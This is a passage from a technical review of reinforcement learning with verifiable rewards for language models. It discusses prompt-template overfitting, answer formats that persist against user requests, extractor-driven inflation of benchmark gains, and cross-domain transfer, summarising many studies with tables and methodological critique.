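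Each template has its own format reward, which the method adds to the reward for a correct answer. For example, if a template requires four tags, the model gets a quarter of a point for each tag that appears exactly once. Templates with no format requirement give every answer the same format reward, so that reward has no effect on GRPO's advantages.

In the table, the number before the slash is an average that weights five math benchmarks equally, and the number after it is an average that weights every question equally. The DAPO runs used two changes from that recipe, a different limit on the size of updates and no KL penalty. PrAg-PO also uses both, so DAPO is the closer comparison.

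| Model | Before RL | GRPO | DAPO | PrAg-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.1 / 37.4 | 42.6 / 48.4 | 44.1 / 49.6 | 45.2 / 51.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 48.9 / 53.5 | 52.8 / 56.5 | 54.4 / 57.6 | 58.2 / 62.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 25.2 / 32.9 | 48.7 / 54.1 | 53.9 / 60.7 | 56.2 / 62.0 |

The gains over DAPO are probably somewhat inflated. Lu and colleagues chose the best checkpoint of every run by its score on these same benchmarks, and for PrAg-PO they reported two checkpoints, one for each way of averaging. With Qwen3-1.7B, these came from steps 1,520 and 720. Almost all of the 2.3-point lead in the first average comes from four problems, two of the 30 in AIME 2024 and two of the 40 in another competition. The reported standard deviations come from testing the same checkpoint five times, so they don't measure how much results would vary between training runs.

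The effect on stability looks larger. Ordinary runs collapsed after roughly 400 to 1,500 steps, while PrAg-PO could keep improving for more than 2,000. A much stronger KL penalty also delayed the collapse, but accuracy was far lower. Lu and colleagues attribute the stability to averaging out the part of the gradient specific to each template. Less exact repetition may also help. If each step used one batch of 128 problems, the best Qwen2.5-Math checkpoint had seen every problem about 41 times, more than the 25 passes that did no significant harm in Tan and colleagues' study. But with 13 templates, it had seen each combination of problem and template only about three times.

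Varying the templates worked less well without format rewards. In a run that rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B only for correct answers, the model largely ignored the templates' instructions and wrote free-form solutions to everything. Its accuracy stayed below that of the run with format rewards, and training collapsed at about 1,500 steps. A correct answer in the model's usual style earned full reward under every template, so the reward did not encourage the model to follow the different instructions.

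These results don't show how well the model handles unseen wording. The main tests used each model's default template, which for the DeepSeek model was one of the 35 used in training. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored about equally well under several templates. Lu and colleagues took this as evidence that no single template was responsible for the gains, but they did not report the same test for a model trained on only one template.

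### Fifteen templates for questions about images

Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, measured how much accuracy models lose under new templates. They trained two models that take both images and text, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, on questions about school exams, medical images and documents. They tested each model on seven benchmarks, once in the training template and once in a stress test that drew from up to fifteen templates with the same meaning. The template-stress gap is accuracy in the stress test minus accuracy in the training template. For example, after GRPO with one template, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 70.1% in the training template on MathVista, a test of math questions with images, and 65.7% in the stress test, a gap of −4.4 points.

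The table gives averages over the seven benchmarks. Every accuracy is a mean of three runs.

| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, training template | Stress test | Gap | Qwen3-VL-8B, training template | Stress test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 49.9% | 0.0 | 55.4% | 55.8% | +0.3 |
| GRPO, one template | 52.2% | 49.2% | −2.9 | 57.5% | 56.3% | −1.3 |
| GRPO, five templates | 51.5% | 50.4% | −1.1 | 57.0% | 56.1% | −0.9 |
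| PIRL | 52.8% | 52.7% | −0.1 | 58.4% | 57.8% | −0.5 |

The 2.9-point gap is larger than the 2.3 points that GRPO with one template had gained. In the stress test, the older model scored slightly worse after training on one template than before training, while training on five preserved a small gain. With the newer model, training on five templates narrowed the gap only because accuracy in the training template was lower, and the stress-test score was no better than with one template.

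PIRL, Tang and colleagues' method, also trains on five templates and makes two further changes, the first of which is to the reward. Standard RLVR gives zero both to a wrong answer and to a right answer in the wrong format, so it doesn't distinguish the two failures. PIRL gives 1 for a correct answer in the requested format, 0 for a wrong answer in that format, and −1 if the grading program finds no answer in the expected place. It also adds a very small score for how closely the response matches the correct answer in meaning.

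The second change imitates rewording. Before the network processes an instruction, it converts each token into a list of numbers. A search procedure, called an adversary, shifts these numbers within a fixed limit in whichever direction lowers the model's reward. The model then trains on the altered instruction, with a penalty if its token probabilities differ from those for the original. The altered numbers need not correspond to any real wording, so the method doesn't depend on a list of paraphrases. It adds about 25% to training time.

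It is unclear whether these additions improve on the five templates alone. On the exam benchmarks, the average gap was −2.3 points for GRPO with one template, about −0.6 with five templates, and +0.6 with full PIRL. Tang and colleagues treat differences within 1.5 points as inconclusive and acknowledge that their experiments don't isolate the effect of the new reward or the adversary.

Another of their tests altered questions and images more heavily, and accuracy on MathVista fell by 47 to 49 points for every version of both models, including the untrained ones. Without the untrained models for comparison, this drop could be mistaken for prompt overfitting. Many of the altered questions had lost their multiple-choice options, which makes the task harder for any model.

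### Paraphrases in image generation

RL can have the same effect on models that generate images. *PromptRL* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the requested objects in the right numbers, colors and positions. The image model SD3 scored 0.58 on the original prompts and 0.63 when a language model paraphrased them. Two RL-trained models scored much higher on the original prompts, but paraphrasing lowered their scores from 0.92 to 0.81 and from 0.88 to 0.77. They still scored well above SD3, so here too some of what they learned from RL carried over to new wording.

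The proposed solution trains a language model to rewrite prompts while the image model trains on the rewrites. The image model then scored 0.94 on the original prompts and 0.97 with its own rewriter, but neither score measures how it would handle paraphrases from another source. Training still had to include the original wording. The image model scored 0.94 when two of the eight images in each group came from the original prompt, but only 0.83 when none did and 0.77 when one did. The rewritten prompts soon produced better images, so the single image from the original prompt almost always got a negative advantage, and the model learned little about how to improve it.

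### When are varied templates enough?

Varied templates can help in two ways, and each requires a different kind of reward. If the templates are only rewordings, the model should give the same answer to all of them, and an ordinary reward for correctness is enough because the model can earn it by relying on the content the templates share. Training on five templates in this way removed about 60% of the gap for Tang and colleagues' older model. Developers can also penalize differences between a model's responses to two versions of a prompt, as the contrastive loss and PIRL do.

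A model should respond differently to templates that contain different instructions, but variety alone does not teach this. The math model that ignored its templates was trained with 13 sets of instructions but rewarded only for the final answer. A penalty for treating two prompts differently would make this worse if only one of them asked for a tagged answer. PIRL's adversary avoids the problem by leaving the requested answer format unchanged.

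The effect of using a particular training template also depends on the type of reward. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B with three templates, one per run, and two rewards based on the probability the model gives to the correct answer. The paper's own reward averages the probabilities of the answer's tokens, and it worked about equally well with every template. The other, from a method called VeriFree, multiplies the probabilities, so one unlikely token can bring the whole reward close to zero. With one of the templates, the VeriFree model's average score was 8 points lower by step 400. *RLPR* did not test unseen templates, so this result shows that a poorly matched template and reward can hold back training, but not whether the model overfits to its template.

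## Does the answer format used in training persist when a user asks for another?

Most RL runs on math reward an answer only if it appears in a fixed format, so that a program can find and score it. If a problem asks how many apples a shop has left after selling 5 of its 12, one format writes the answer as `#### 7` and another as `\boxed{7}`. If every training prompt asks for the same format, the model can earn full reward without using the format instruction.

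### Trained on the box, asked for the hash signs

In *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They did five pairs of runs, requesting and rewarding the hash format in one run of each pair and the boxed format in the other. Each run took 100 steps of 32 prompts, or 3,200 draws from a pool of 7,377 questions.

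They then gave every model 1,319 test questions twice, once asking for each format. They counted a response as compliant if it had an answer in the requested format, even if the answer was wrong or the other format appeared too.

| Pair of runs | Boxed training, asked for hash: complied | Boxed training, asked for hash: complied without also using a box | Hash training, asked for box: complied |
|---|---|---|---|
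| Before training | 95.5% | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| 1 | 60.1% | 5.7% | 99.6% |
| 2 | 25.6% | 7.7% | 99.8% |
| 3 | 98.0% | 94.3% | 99.5% |
| 4 | 59.5% | 27.8% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 21.1% | 3.6% | 99.9% |

In four of the five runs, training on boxed answers lowered compliance with requests for the hash format by 35 to 74 percentage points, from 95.45%. In the fifth, compliance rose by 2.5 points. The runs differed only in their random seed, so a single run could have shown either a large drop or no drop. In the four runs where compliance fell, 3,082 responses lacked the hash answer, and 3,071 of those had a box instead.

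The result held when the request was reworded. Chang and colleagues tested two paraphrases, one of which was "Give the final answer after '####'", on 300 of the questions. Averaged over the five runs, boxed training lowered compliance by 42 points with the original wording and by 34 and 41 points with the paraphrases. With all three wordings, compliance fell in the same four runs and rose in the fifth.

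The models could still do the arithmetic. When answers counted only if they were in the requested format, training on that format gave an average advantage of 42.7 points, summed over the two requests. When a checker accepted the correct answer anywhere in the response, the advantage disappeared (−0.2 points).

Hash training did no comparable harm to boxed answers. The mixture account offers a possible reason, though Chang and colleagues did not test it. Qwen models readily box their math answers, so a policy of always using a box probably starts with a lot of weight. Boxed training rewards that policy as much as one that follows the request, so chance may decide which gains weight. Hash training does not reward the always-box policy. It would reward a policy of always using hash signs, but that policy probably starts with too little weight to overtake the one that follows the request.

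### Changing only the marker

Supervised training produced the conflict with either format. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on two sets of worked solutions that were identical except that one marked the final answer with hash signs and the other with a box. The training prompts contained no format instruction. The model trained on hash signs gave a correct answer in the requested format 53.5% of the time when asked for hash signs, and never when asked for a box. The model trained on boxes did so 55.4% of the time when asked for a box, and almost never when asked for hash signs. These figures are averages over three runs, which hardly differed.

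Before this training, the model had strongly preferred the box, so changing the marker was enough to reverse that preference. Training on the worked solutions also lowered accuracy, counting answers in any format, from about 70% to about 55% with either marker.

In RL, the preference for the trained format depends on whether the reward requires that format. Chang and colleagues trained another small model, SmolLM2-1.7B, with and without a reward that required the marker. With the requirement, the advantage of having trained on the requested format was 64 points of compliance, summed over the two requests. When any correct answer earned the reward, the advantage was −6.5 points. They did only one run of each kind, and the model initially followed only 29% of hash requests and 17% of boxed requests. Dropping the requirement avoids reinforcing one format, but it doesn't teach a model to follow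 requests for another, as Lu and colleagues found in their run without format rewards.

Training on one answer format also does not always make a model ignore requests for another. OLMo-2-7B followed over 97% of requests for JSON or XML before any RL, and in three pairs of runs, training on one did not reduce compliance with requests for the other.

### A habit of writing whole numbers

The hash-trained models had learned something else from GSM8K, where nearly all the answers are whole numbers. Chang and colleagues tested the first of these models on MATH500, where many answers are not whole numbers, and asked for the hash format.

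| Answers to MATH500 after the hash signs | Before training | After hash training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, where the solution is a non-negative whole number (320 problems) | 178 | 246 |
| Correct, where it is anything else (180 problems) | 87 | 13 |
| Only digits, where it is anything else (180 problems) | 3 | 159 |

After training, 67 responses had the right answer in a box and a wrong one after the hash signs, compared with 3 before training. In one, the model boxed −50 and then wrote `#### 50`. In another, it boxed the complex number 6+9i and reported 69.

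The total number of correct hash answers fell only from 265 to 259, because the gain on whole numbers offset most of the loss on everything else. In the other two hash-trained models that Chang and colleagues tested on MATH500, the total rose by 11 and 16 percentage points. But all three models lost 7 to 11 points under the checker that scans the whole response. The training set was uniform in both the marker and what followed it, and the model seems to have learned the two together.

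### How a change of format can look like a better answer

Benchmarks usually rely on an answer extractor, a program that finds the answer in a model's text and compares it with the solution. If RL changes where a model puts its answers, the extractor may find more of them, which would raise the score even if the answers are no better.

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured this by scoring the same stored outputs twice. One score came from an extractor copied from public evaluation or training code. The other came from a fixed extractor that accepts an answer in a box or in a phrase such as "the answer is B". If $g_{\text{rep}}$ is the gain from RL according to the public extractor and $g_{\text{fix}}$ is the gain according to the fixed one, then

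$$\text{format gain}=g_{\text{rep}}-g_{\text{fix}},\qquad \text{format share}=\frac{g_{\text{rep}}-g_{\text{fix}}}{g_{\text{rep}}}.$$

One comparison used 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test of school science. On a question about average speed, the base model Qwen2.5-7B ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s," while a version trained with RL on math ended with B in a box. An extractor that reads only boxes credits the second answer but not the first. With that extractor, the trained version scored 30.6 points higher than the base model over all 500 questions. With a corrected extractor, the gain was 9.8 points, so the other 20.8 points, or 68% of the original gain, came from the answer format.

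Even 9.8 is probably too high, because the fixed extractor missed some of the base model's answers.

| How the same ARC-Challenge outputs were read | Gain from RL |
|---|---|
| Answers in a box only | +30.6 |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | +9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math's extractor, which also takes letters from the text | +1.0 |
| An extractor that looks for a line reading "Answer: B" | −1.8 |

Lyu also used language models to grade both models' responses to 80 of the questions. The graders marked 90% of each model's responses correct.

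Across three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics and four pairs of base and RL models, the average gain from RL was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with the fixed extractor. Format accounted for a pooled 82% of the gain measured with the public extractors (95% interval, 77% to 87%). On math benchmarks with free-form answers, where both models already boxed nearly all their answers, extractors that read only boxes showed almost no gain from format.

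As a check on the fixed extractor, two language models classified 2,720 of the responses, with the source of each response hidden, and a third decided the cases where they differed. The format share was 77% by this method and 82% by the extractor, a difference within sampling error.

### How far the 82% applies

All four pairs are models with about seven billion parameters from one family of releases, SimpleRL, and three start from Qwen models. Lyu also chose which extractor to use on each test. Extractors that look for a box first account for nearly all of the reported gain, but their own developers don't use them on these tests. For Qwen2.5-Math's extractor, the share was 56%. The pooled figure includes only comparisons with a clear reported gain. Including every comparison that the fixed extractor could read and that showed any change lowers it to 75%.

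The result was very different for a larger pair, Qwen2.5-32B and a version trained with the DAPO recipe. The format share was 2.1%, with an interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. Lyu had declared in advance that a share below 40% on this pair would limit the main result to models of 7B and smaller. But model size may not be the reason for the low share. RL produces a format gain only if it gets the model to put more of its answers in a box, and here it mostly didn't. The 32B base model already used a box 99% of the time when the prompt asked for one, and the RL model used one only 15% of the time when the prompt didn't.

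It can also be unclear what should count as format. In an earlier test with a different prompt, one base model gave no readable answer in 45% of its outputs, and the format share for that pair and benchmark was 31% instead of nearly 90%. Much of the remaining gain came from stating an answer at all, which counts as real improvement under the fixed extractor. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) describes a similar problem in Qwen before RL. After finishing a solution, the model often began writing a new user message, which broke the evaluation program and sharply lowered the baseline score. RL corrected this, which benefits users but does not show whether the model reasons better.

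Lyu's figures also can't be subtracted from published results, because the prompts and sampling settings differ. But at least 13 of 17 sets of multiple-choice results outside mathematics in recent releases were scored by extracting answers from generated text, so they could include some format gain.

### What this means for claims of transfer

The same change in format can make transfer look better or worse, depending on which part of the response is scored. On MATH500 with a hash request, the first boxed-trained model's score fell from 53.0% to 42.6% when only hash answers counted, but rose slightly, from 73.4% to 74.2%, when the whole response was checked. The model still boxed the right answer on 72 of the 89 problems it appeared to have lost. A researcher who saw only the hash score might conclude that training on easy word problems had made the model worse at competition math.

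Answer format can also distort scores inside the training domain, as the experiments with a single training problem suggested. When the prompt asked for a hash answer, training on GSM8K raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on new GSM8K questions from 11.1% to 75.4%. With an extractor that used the last number in the response when it found no hash answer, the score rose only from 70.7% to 75.4%. Two people who judged a sample of the responses estimated that correct answers rose by 2 to 5 points, but the margin of error included a possible loss.

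A homogeneous answer format can therefore inflate the apparent gain from RL while making the model worse at following instructions. These two effects need separate measurements. Rescoring stored outputs with a second extractor shows how much of a gain comes from format, and it requires no new training. Testing whether the model can still produce a format that training never rewarded requires asking for that format and comparing compliance before and after RL. Compliance matters even when the answer is correct, because software that reads only the requested field will miss an answer placed elsewhere.

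### Following other instructions after RL on math

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models follow instructions about more than where to put the answer. Its benchmark, MathIF, has 420 math problems, each with one to three added constraints, such as answering in Chinese or using no commas. The best of 23 reasoning models followed every constraint on only 50.7% of the problems.

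To see what training contributes, Fu and colleagues trained several Qwen2.5 models on math. The results for the 7B base model were the clearest.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Followed every constraint | Average on math benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| SFT on long reasoning | 7.9% | 23.1% |
| SFT, then RL | 7.6% | 32.8% |
| RL only | 10.5% | 28.4% |
| RL only, with a small reward for reasoning tags | 14.5% | 24.8% |

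SFT did more harm than RL. After RL alone, the other three models followed every constraint on only two to eight fewer of the 420 problems, which is weak evidence of any loss.

Longer reasoning may partly explain why models fail to follow instructions. When Fu and colleagues continued RL on a small model that already wrote long solutions, limiting its responses to 1,000 tokens raised compliance from 17.1% to 19.1% but lowered its math average from 36.1% to 28.7%. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, compliance fell to 14.3% and the math average rose to 39.8%. Repeating the constraint at the end of the reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's compliance from 43.8% to 59.3%, although it then solved fewer problems. A model may therefore break an instruction because it appeared far back in the text, not because training rewarded a conflicting format. The boxed answers in Chang and colleagues' study fit the training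 explanation better, since the model replaced the requested format with the one it had trained on.

In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 7,500 math problems and tested it on IFEval, the benchmark of explicit instructions. Its success rate on a single attempt rose by 6.5 points, but the share of prompts on which it succeeded at least once in 32 attempts fell by 9.8 points. More prompts had either all successes or all failures. A second model and a second benchmark showed the same pattern, though the researchers trained each model only once. Prompts on which the model always fails would give later GRPO training nothing to reinforce.

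On a subset of MathIF, the same kind of training raised the share of correct answers from 35.9% to 47.2%, while the share of responses that followed every constraint stayed at about 25%. Only 11.8% of responses did both, up from 9.4%. Fu and colleagues instead found a drop in constraint-following in Qwen2.5-7B, but both studies started from base models that followed few constraints. Chang and colleagues' 7B model had complied with nearly every request before RL, so its compliance could fall much further.

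Training a model to follow instructions can also change the format of its answers to math problems. Wei and colleagues rewarded the same base model only for meeting explicit constraints, and it increasingly began its responses to competition problems with an answer instead of a derivation. "Answer" became its most likely first word. It also solved fewer of the problems, even with 32 attempts at each. The trained model solved more when it was forced to begin with step-by-step reasoning, so it had kept at least some of its ability.

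*VerIF* (2025) reports a better outcome from RL on instruction-following prompts. The training prompts were all single requests in English, yet the model also improved at following instructions in other languages, in longer conversations and in system messages, with no loss in math. The paper recommends adding such prompts to RL for reasoning. The reward may explain the difference from Wei and colleagues' result, since their checkers tested only the constraints and a short answer with no reasoning could get full reward. Wei and colleagues also trained on math and instructions one after the other, so their results don't show the effect of mixing the two in one run.

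## Does training on one domain help or harm performance in others?

RL on math can make a model better or worse at programming, depending largely on the starting model and on how the test extracts the model's answers.

### How researchers measure transfer between domains

The usual experiment trains one copy of a model on each domain and one more copy on all the domains together, then tests every copy on every domain. *Harmony in Diversity* (2026) gives the objective of the mixed run as a weighted sum over $M$ domains:

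$$J(\pi)=\sum_{d=1}^{M}\alpha_d\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_d,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R_d(x,y)\big].$$

Here $D_d$ is the prompt distribution of domain $d$, $R_d$ is the program that scores answers to its prompts, and $\alpha_d$ is the domain's share of the training prompts. The shares add up to 1, so in a single-domain run, one share is 1 and the rest are 0.

If a run processes $B$ prompts in total, domain $d$ supplies $\alpha_d B$ of them. A mixed run with the same $B$ as a single-domain run therefore trains on fewer prompts from each domain, and a mixed run that matches the single-domain count in each domain has to be longer. Keeping $B$ fixed tests how to allocate a fixed budget, while matching the count in each domain tests whether adding data from other domains does any harm. Many papers use the longer mixed run but draw conclusions about how to allocate a fixed budget.

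Cross-domain results also depend on which checkpoint is evaluated. A model trained only on math may reach its best math score at one step and its best average across domains at another, so choosing the checkpoint with the best average understates how well the model can do at math and hides some of its losses in other domains. Pretraining also affects the results, since a Qwen2.5 model's math scores can rise even when its RL training teaches it no math.

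### Six domains, alone and together

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, assembled Guru, a collection of 92,000 problems in math, code, science, logic, tables and simulation (working out a program's output or input). They drew 3,000 problems from each domain and trained Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on each set separately, then on all 18,000 problems together.

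Math, code and science scores rose even when the training problems came from other domains. Logic, simulation and table scores rose little unless the model had trained on that domain. Training on other domains also helped much less on harder benchmarks. It helped with MATH500 and HumanEval, a test of short programs, more than with AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench, which uses competition programming problems. The pattern was similar at both model sizes. Cheng and colleagues propose that pretraining covers math, code and science heavily, so RL on almost anything can elicit those abilities, while the other three domains require the model to learn something new.

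The mixed run did about as well as the specialists on each test, and sometimes better. But it used six times as many problems, including the same 3,000 from the domain being tested. The comparison therefore shows that adding 15,000 problems from other domains did no visible harm, but it doesn't test whether 18,000 mixed problems are better than 18,000 math problems. The specialists also repeated their problems more often. With 512 prompts per step, a specialist went through its whole set about every six steps, and the mixed run about every 35. After 150 steps, a specialist had seen each problem about 26 times, close to the highest number of repetitions at which Tan and colleagues found no significant harm. Cheng and colleagues also chose every run's checkpoint by its average score over 13 tests from all the domains, which favors the mixed run.

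To avoid mistaking better formatting for better reasoning, they trained until validation accuracy leveled off, used the same system prompt throughout, and did not let the reward depend on reasoning tags. Some of the gap between domains may still come from format. On Zebra puzzles (logic grids), their Guru-32B, trained on the whole collection, scored 45.2%, while another open 32-billion-parameter model, trained mainly on math, scored 0.5%. The test gives partial credit, so a model of that size should get more than 0.5% unless the scoring program can't parse most of its answers. This test accounts for 2.6 points of Guru-32B's 6.7-point average lead over that model across 17 benchmarks. Logic may need its own training data partly because its answers have an unusual layout.

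Transfer also depended on which math problems the model trained on. Cheng and colleagues separately trained the 7B model for 200 steps on either unfiltered math problems or mostly harder ones. The harder set raised the best AIME 2024 score from 15.8% to 21.7% but lowered the best HumanEval score from 82.3% to 73.1%. HumanEval accuracy collapsed after about 100 steps on the harder set, so the final model scored even lower. Scores fell by 3.0 points on one table test and rose by 3.5 on a harder one.

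### Math, code and puzzles in every combination

In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), Li, Pan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on every combination of three domains. The math set had 10,000 competition-style problems and 10,000 games of Countdown. The code set had 12,000 problems. The puzzle set had 5,400 puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie, along with 2,400 logic grids.

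The table gives average scores for the base model on three math tests, two code tests and two puzzle tests. The code score in the last row follows from the reported overall average.

| Training data | Math | Code | Puzzles | All seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 67.5 | 9.1 | 31.5 |
| Math | 47.5 | 64.2 | 22.4 | 45.1 |
| Code | 19.2 | 74.0 | 22.6 | 35.8 |
| Puzzles | 29.5 | 71.4 | 62.0 | 50.7 |
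| Math and code | 47.2 | 75.1 | 25.3 | 48.9 |
| Math and puzzles | 49.7 | 44.9 | 49.8 | 48.4 |
| Code and puzzles | 32.1 | 74.9 | 55.2 | 50.9 |
| All three | 49.8 | 73.6 | 49.7 | 56.6 |

Training on all three domains gave the best overall average, though it also used the most data. Whenever a mixture included math or code, the score in that domain was close to or slightly above that of a model trained on that domain alone. Adding other domains to puzzle training lowered puzzle scores by 7 to 12 points. The largest loss was in code after training on math and puzzles together, even though math alone had lowered the code score much less and puzzles alone had raised it.

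The individual tests suggest that format explains much of these changes. Training on code raised the puzzle average by 13.5 points, but all of the gain came from Zebra puzzles, where the score rose from 0.3% to 31.2%. Scores on knights and knaves fell from 17.9% to 13.9%. The instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 31.5% on Zebra before any RL, so code training probably taught the base model to give answers that the scoring program could read, rather than teaching it logic. In math, about 18 of the 25 points gained came from Countdown, where the base model had scored 1% because it often failed to use every number exactly once.

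The losses are just as hard to interpret. HumanEval and MBPP both test the writing of short programs, so a real loss of programming ability should lower both scores. Training on the competition problems alone raised HumanEval from 70.1% to 82.0% but lowered MBPP from 64.8% to 39.2%.

Li and colleagues also tested models in templates other than the training template. The base model trained on knights and knaves scored 51.8% on MBPP in its training template, 13 points lower than before RL. In Qwen's own template it scored 64.4%, which erased nearly all of the apparent loss. With no template it scored 3.0%, and its score on knights and knaves fell from 94.3% to 31.3%. After the same training, the instruction-tuned model scored 73.2% on MATH500 in the training template and 1.8% in Qwen's. Without scores for the untrained models in the other templates, we can't tell how much of this sensitivity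 came from RL. But the differences between templates are larger than most of those between domains in the table.

Whether training on one domain helped or harmed the others also depended on the starting model. After training on code, the base model got worse on four of the five math and puzzle tests, while the instruction-tuned model improved on four of the five. Li and colleagues found that code training had made the base model format its answers on other tests inconsistently, so the scoring program couldn't extract them. The instruction-tuned model may have had less of this problem because it had already learned to answer in a requested format.

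### Law, medicine and other unseen domains

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026) tested whether RL gains carry over to domains that depend more on knowledge. It compared 18 released RL models, each with the model it was trained from, on 16 benchmarks in math, code and "knowledge-intensive" subjects such as law, finance and medicine. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.9 points in the domains each model had trained on and fell by an average of 3.2 points in the others.

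The models varied widely around these averages. Eight of the 18 got worse even in their own training domains. One 7B code model gained 30 points in its domain and lost 23 outside it, while the 14B model from the same project gained about 25 points in both. Changes that large may depend more on whether the answers were readable than on reasoning. The medians are closer to zero, with a gain of 1.7 points in the training domains and a loss of 2.5 outside them.

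The controlled part of the study is stronger evidence. Hu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 40,000 problems in math, code or knowledge-intensive subjects, using one pass through the data and the same settings each time. Training on math raised math and code scores but lowered scores on the knowledge tests. Training on code also lowered the knowledge scores. Training on knowledge questions raised math scores but lowered scores on the knowledge tests. This may be because the knowledge-intensive subjects have little in common, so practice with one set of questions doesn't teach the facts or style of judgment that another needs.

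In the math run, accuracy rose by 3.1 points on math and fell by 1.8 on the other domains combined. The gap between the two grew during training, then leveled off. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, training on math raised accuracy by 6.5 points on math and 1.4 on the other domains, and both gains were statistically significant. Hu and colleagues emphasize that the gap was about five points for both models, but for someone deciding whether to train on math, it matters more that one model lost accuracy in the other domains and the other model gained. Tan and colleagues, who also trained on math alone, found only weak transfer to other domains.

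Transfer looks better when the other domains also reward step-by-step reasoning. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 14 million examples covering math, code, science, chat and tool use, then ran RL on five domains.

| RL training | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval | Tool use (BFCL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0 | 55.9 | 42.7 | 79.5 | 50.1 |
| Math | 77.7 | 59.6 | 58.5 | 80.6 | 50.3 |
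| Code | 61.6 | 65.0 | 46.6 | 78.7 | 50.6 |
| Science | 64.7 | 57.7 | 53.8 | 78.9 | 49.6 |
| Following instructions | 67.8 | 60.8 | 49.6 | 90.9 | 50.6 |
| Tool use | 57.6 | 63.0 | 46.1 | 81.3 | 59.1 |
| All five | 81.2 | 63.2 | 53.6 | 93.5 | 60.7 |

No single-domain run lowered any of these scores by as much as a point. Training on math, code or science improved scores in the other two, and math training raised the graduate-level science score more than science training did. Tool use improved only when the training set included tool-use prompts. Rollouts from the other domains contain no tool calls or multi-turn exchanges, so a model trained on them gets no practice with either.

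The mixed run lasted 1,000 steps and each specialist run 400. If the mixed run drew evenly from the combined data, about 12% of its prompts were for tool use, the equivalent of 117 full steps. Yet the mixed run scored slightly higher on tool use than the specialist did after 400 steps. In a comparison with similar budgets, a mixed run of 1,000 steps averaged 4.15 points higher over nine benchmarks than five separate 200-step runs. Combining five fully trained specialists into one model gave about the same results as the mixed run, but the mixed run took 58.3% as many GPU hours.

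The choice of tests may explain part of the disagreement with Hu and colleagues. None of the five domains here resembles law or medicine, where a correct answer depends more on the model's existing knowledge.

### Math and code in conflict

*Ring-lite* (Ling Team, 2025) reported that mixing math and code made RL less effective. The team ran the same comparison on Ring-lite and two 7B models. Ring-lite is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token (2.75 of its 16.8 billion parameters). All three models had already learned long reasoning through distillation, which is SFT on a stronger model's answers.

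| Starting model | RL training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Math | 59.6 | 49.9 | 39.7 |
| | Code | 55.6 | 48.9 | 42.6 |
| | Both | 58.4 | 49.8 | 42.2 |
| Ring-distill-Qwen-7B | Math | 66.8 | 58.2 | 50.7 |
| | Code | 55.2 | 55.3 | 47.9 |
| | Both | 62.9 | 58.7 | 49.7 |
| Ring-lite | Math | 78.5 | 61.6 | 61.1 |
| | Code | 73.1 | 61.3 | 59.3 |
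| | Both | 76.8 | 61.8 | 60.4 |

On both AIME and LiveCodeBench, the mixed run always scored between the two specialists. We would expect this if the runs were about equally long and the mixed run had less of the more useful data. With two of the three models, the mixed run was better at programming than the run trained only on code.

Surprisingly, math training was better for programming than code training, but only in the two models that the Ling Team had distilled. With DeepSeek's model, code training was better. Two of the models in the table are the same size and from the same Qwen family, so the Ling Team suggest that the difference comes from the long solutions used for SFT. Their own SFT set was 64.5% math and 25.5% code.

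The amount of SFT also affected how much RL helped. RL added 11.0 points to Ring-distill-Qwen-7B's average after three passes through the SFT data, but only 0.1 after nine. The extra passes had made the model's answers more predictable, so it explored less during RL and its reward collapsed earlier. Ring-lite still gained 7.9 points from RL after nine passes. Two labs could therefore run the same RL mixture on models of the same size and reach opposite conclusions about it.

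The team's solution was to train on math first, then on code and science. Compared with mixing everything from the start, this raised AIME 2025 from 64.1% to 65.7% and LiveCodeBench from 60.0% to 61.9%. With twice as much code and science data, the gains were 2.4 and 2.0 points. These gains are small, and staging may not explain all of them, because the second stage also raised the length limit from 24,576 to 32,768 tokens and the report doesn't state whether the mixed run got the same increase.

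Other studies also find that order matters, but no single order works best in all of them. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), training on math and then science worked better than mixing them, while logic and science worked best mixed. Training on puzzles after math lowered the math score, and training on puzzles or science first made math harder to learn. For math and chat, *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) found that training on chat first generally works better.

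Some apparent conflict between domains may be conflict between the rewards used to score the answers. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) mixed chat prompts with math prompts and scored both with the same reward model. The trained model kept its math gains and got most of the improvement on open-ended questions that chat training alone would give. When the prompts with checkable answers were questions from the web, scoring those with a program and the chat prompts with the reward model gave weaker results on open-ended tests.

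### Changing the proportions

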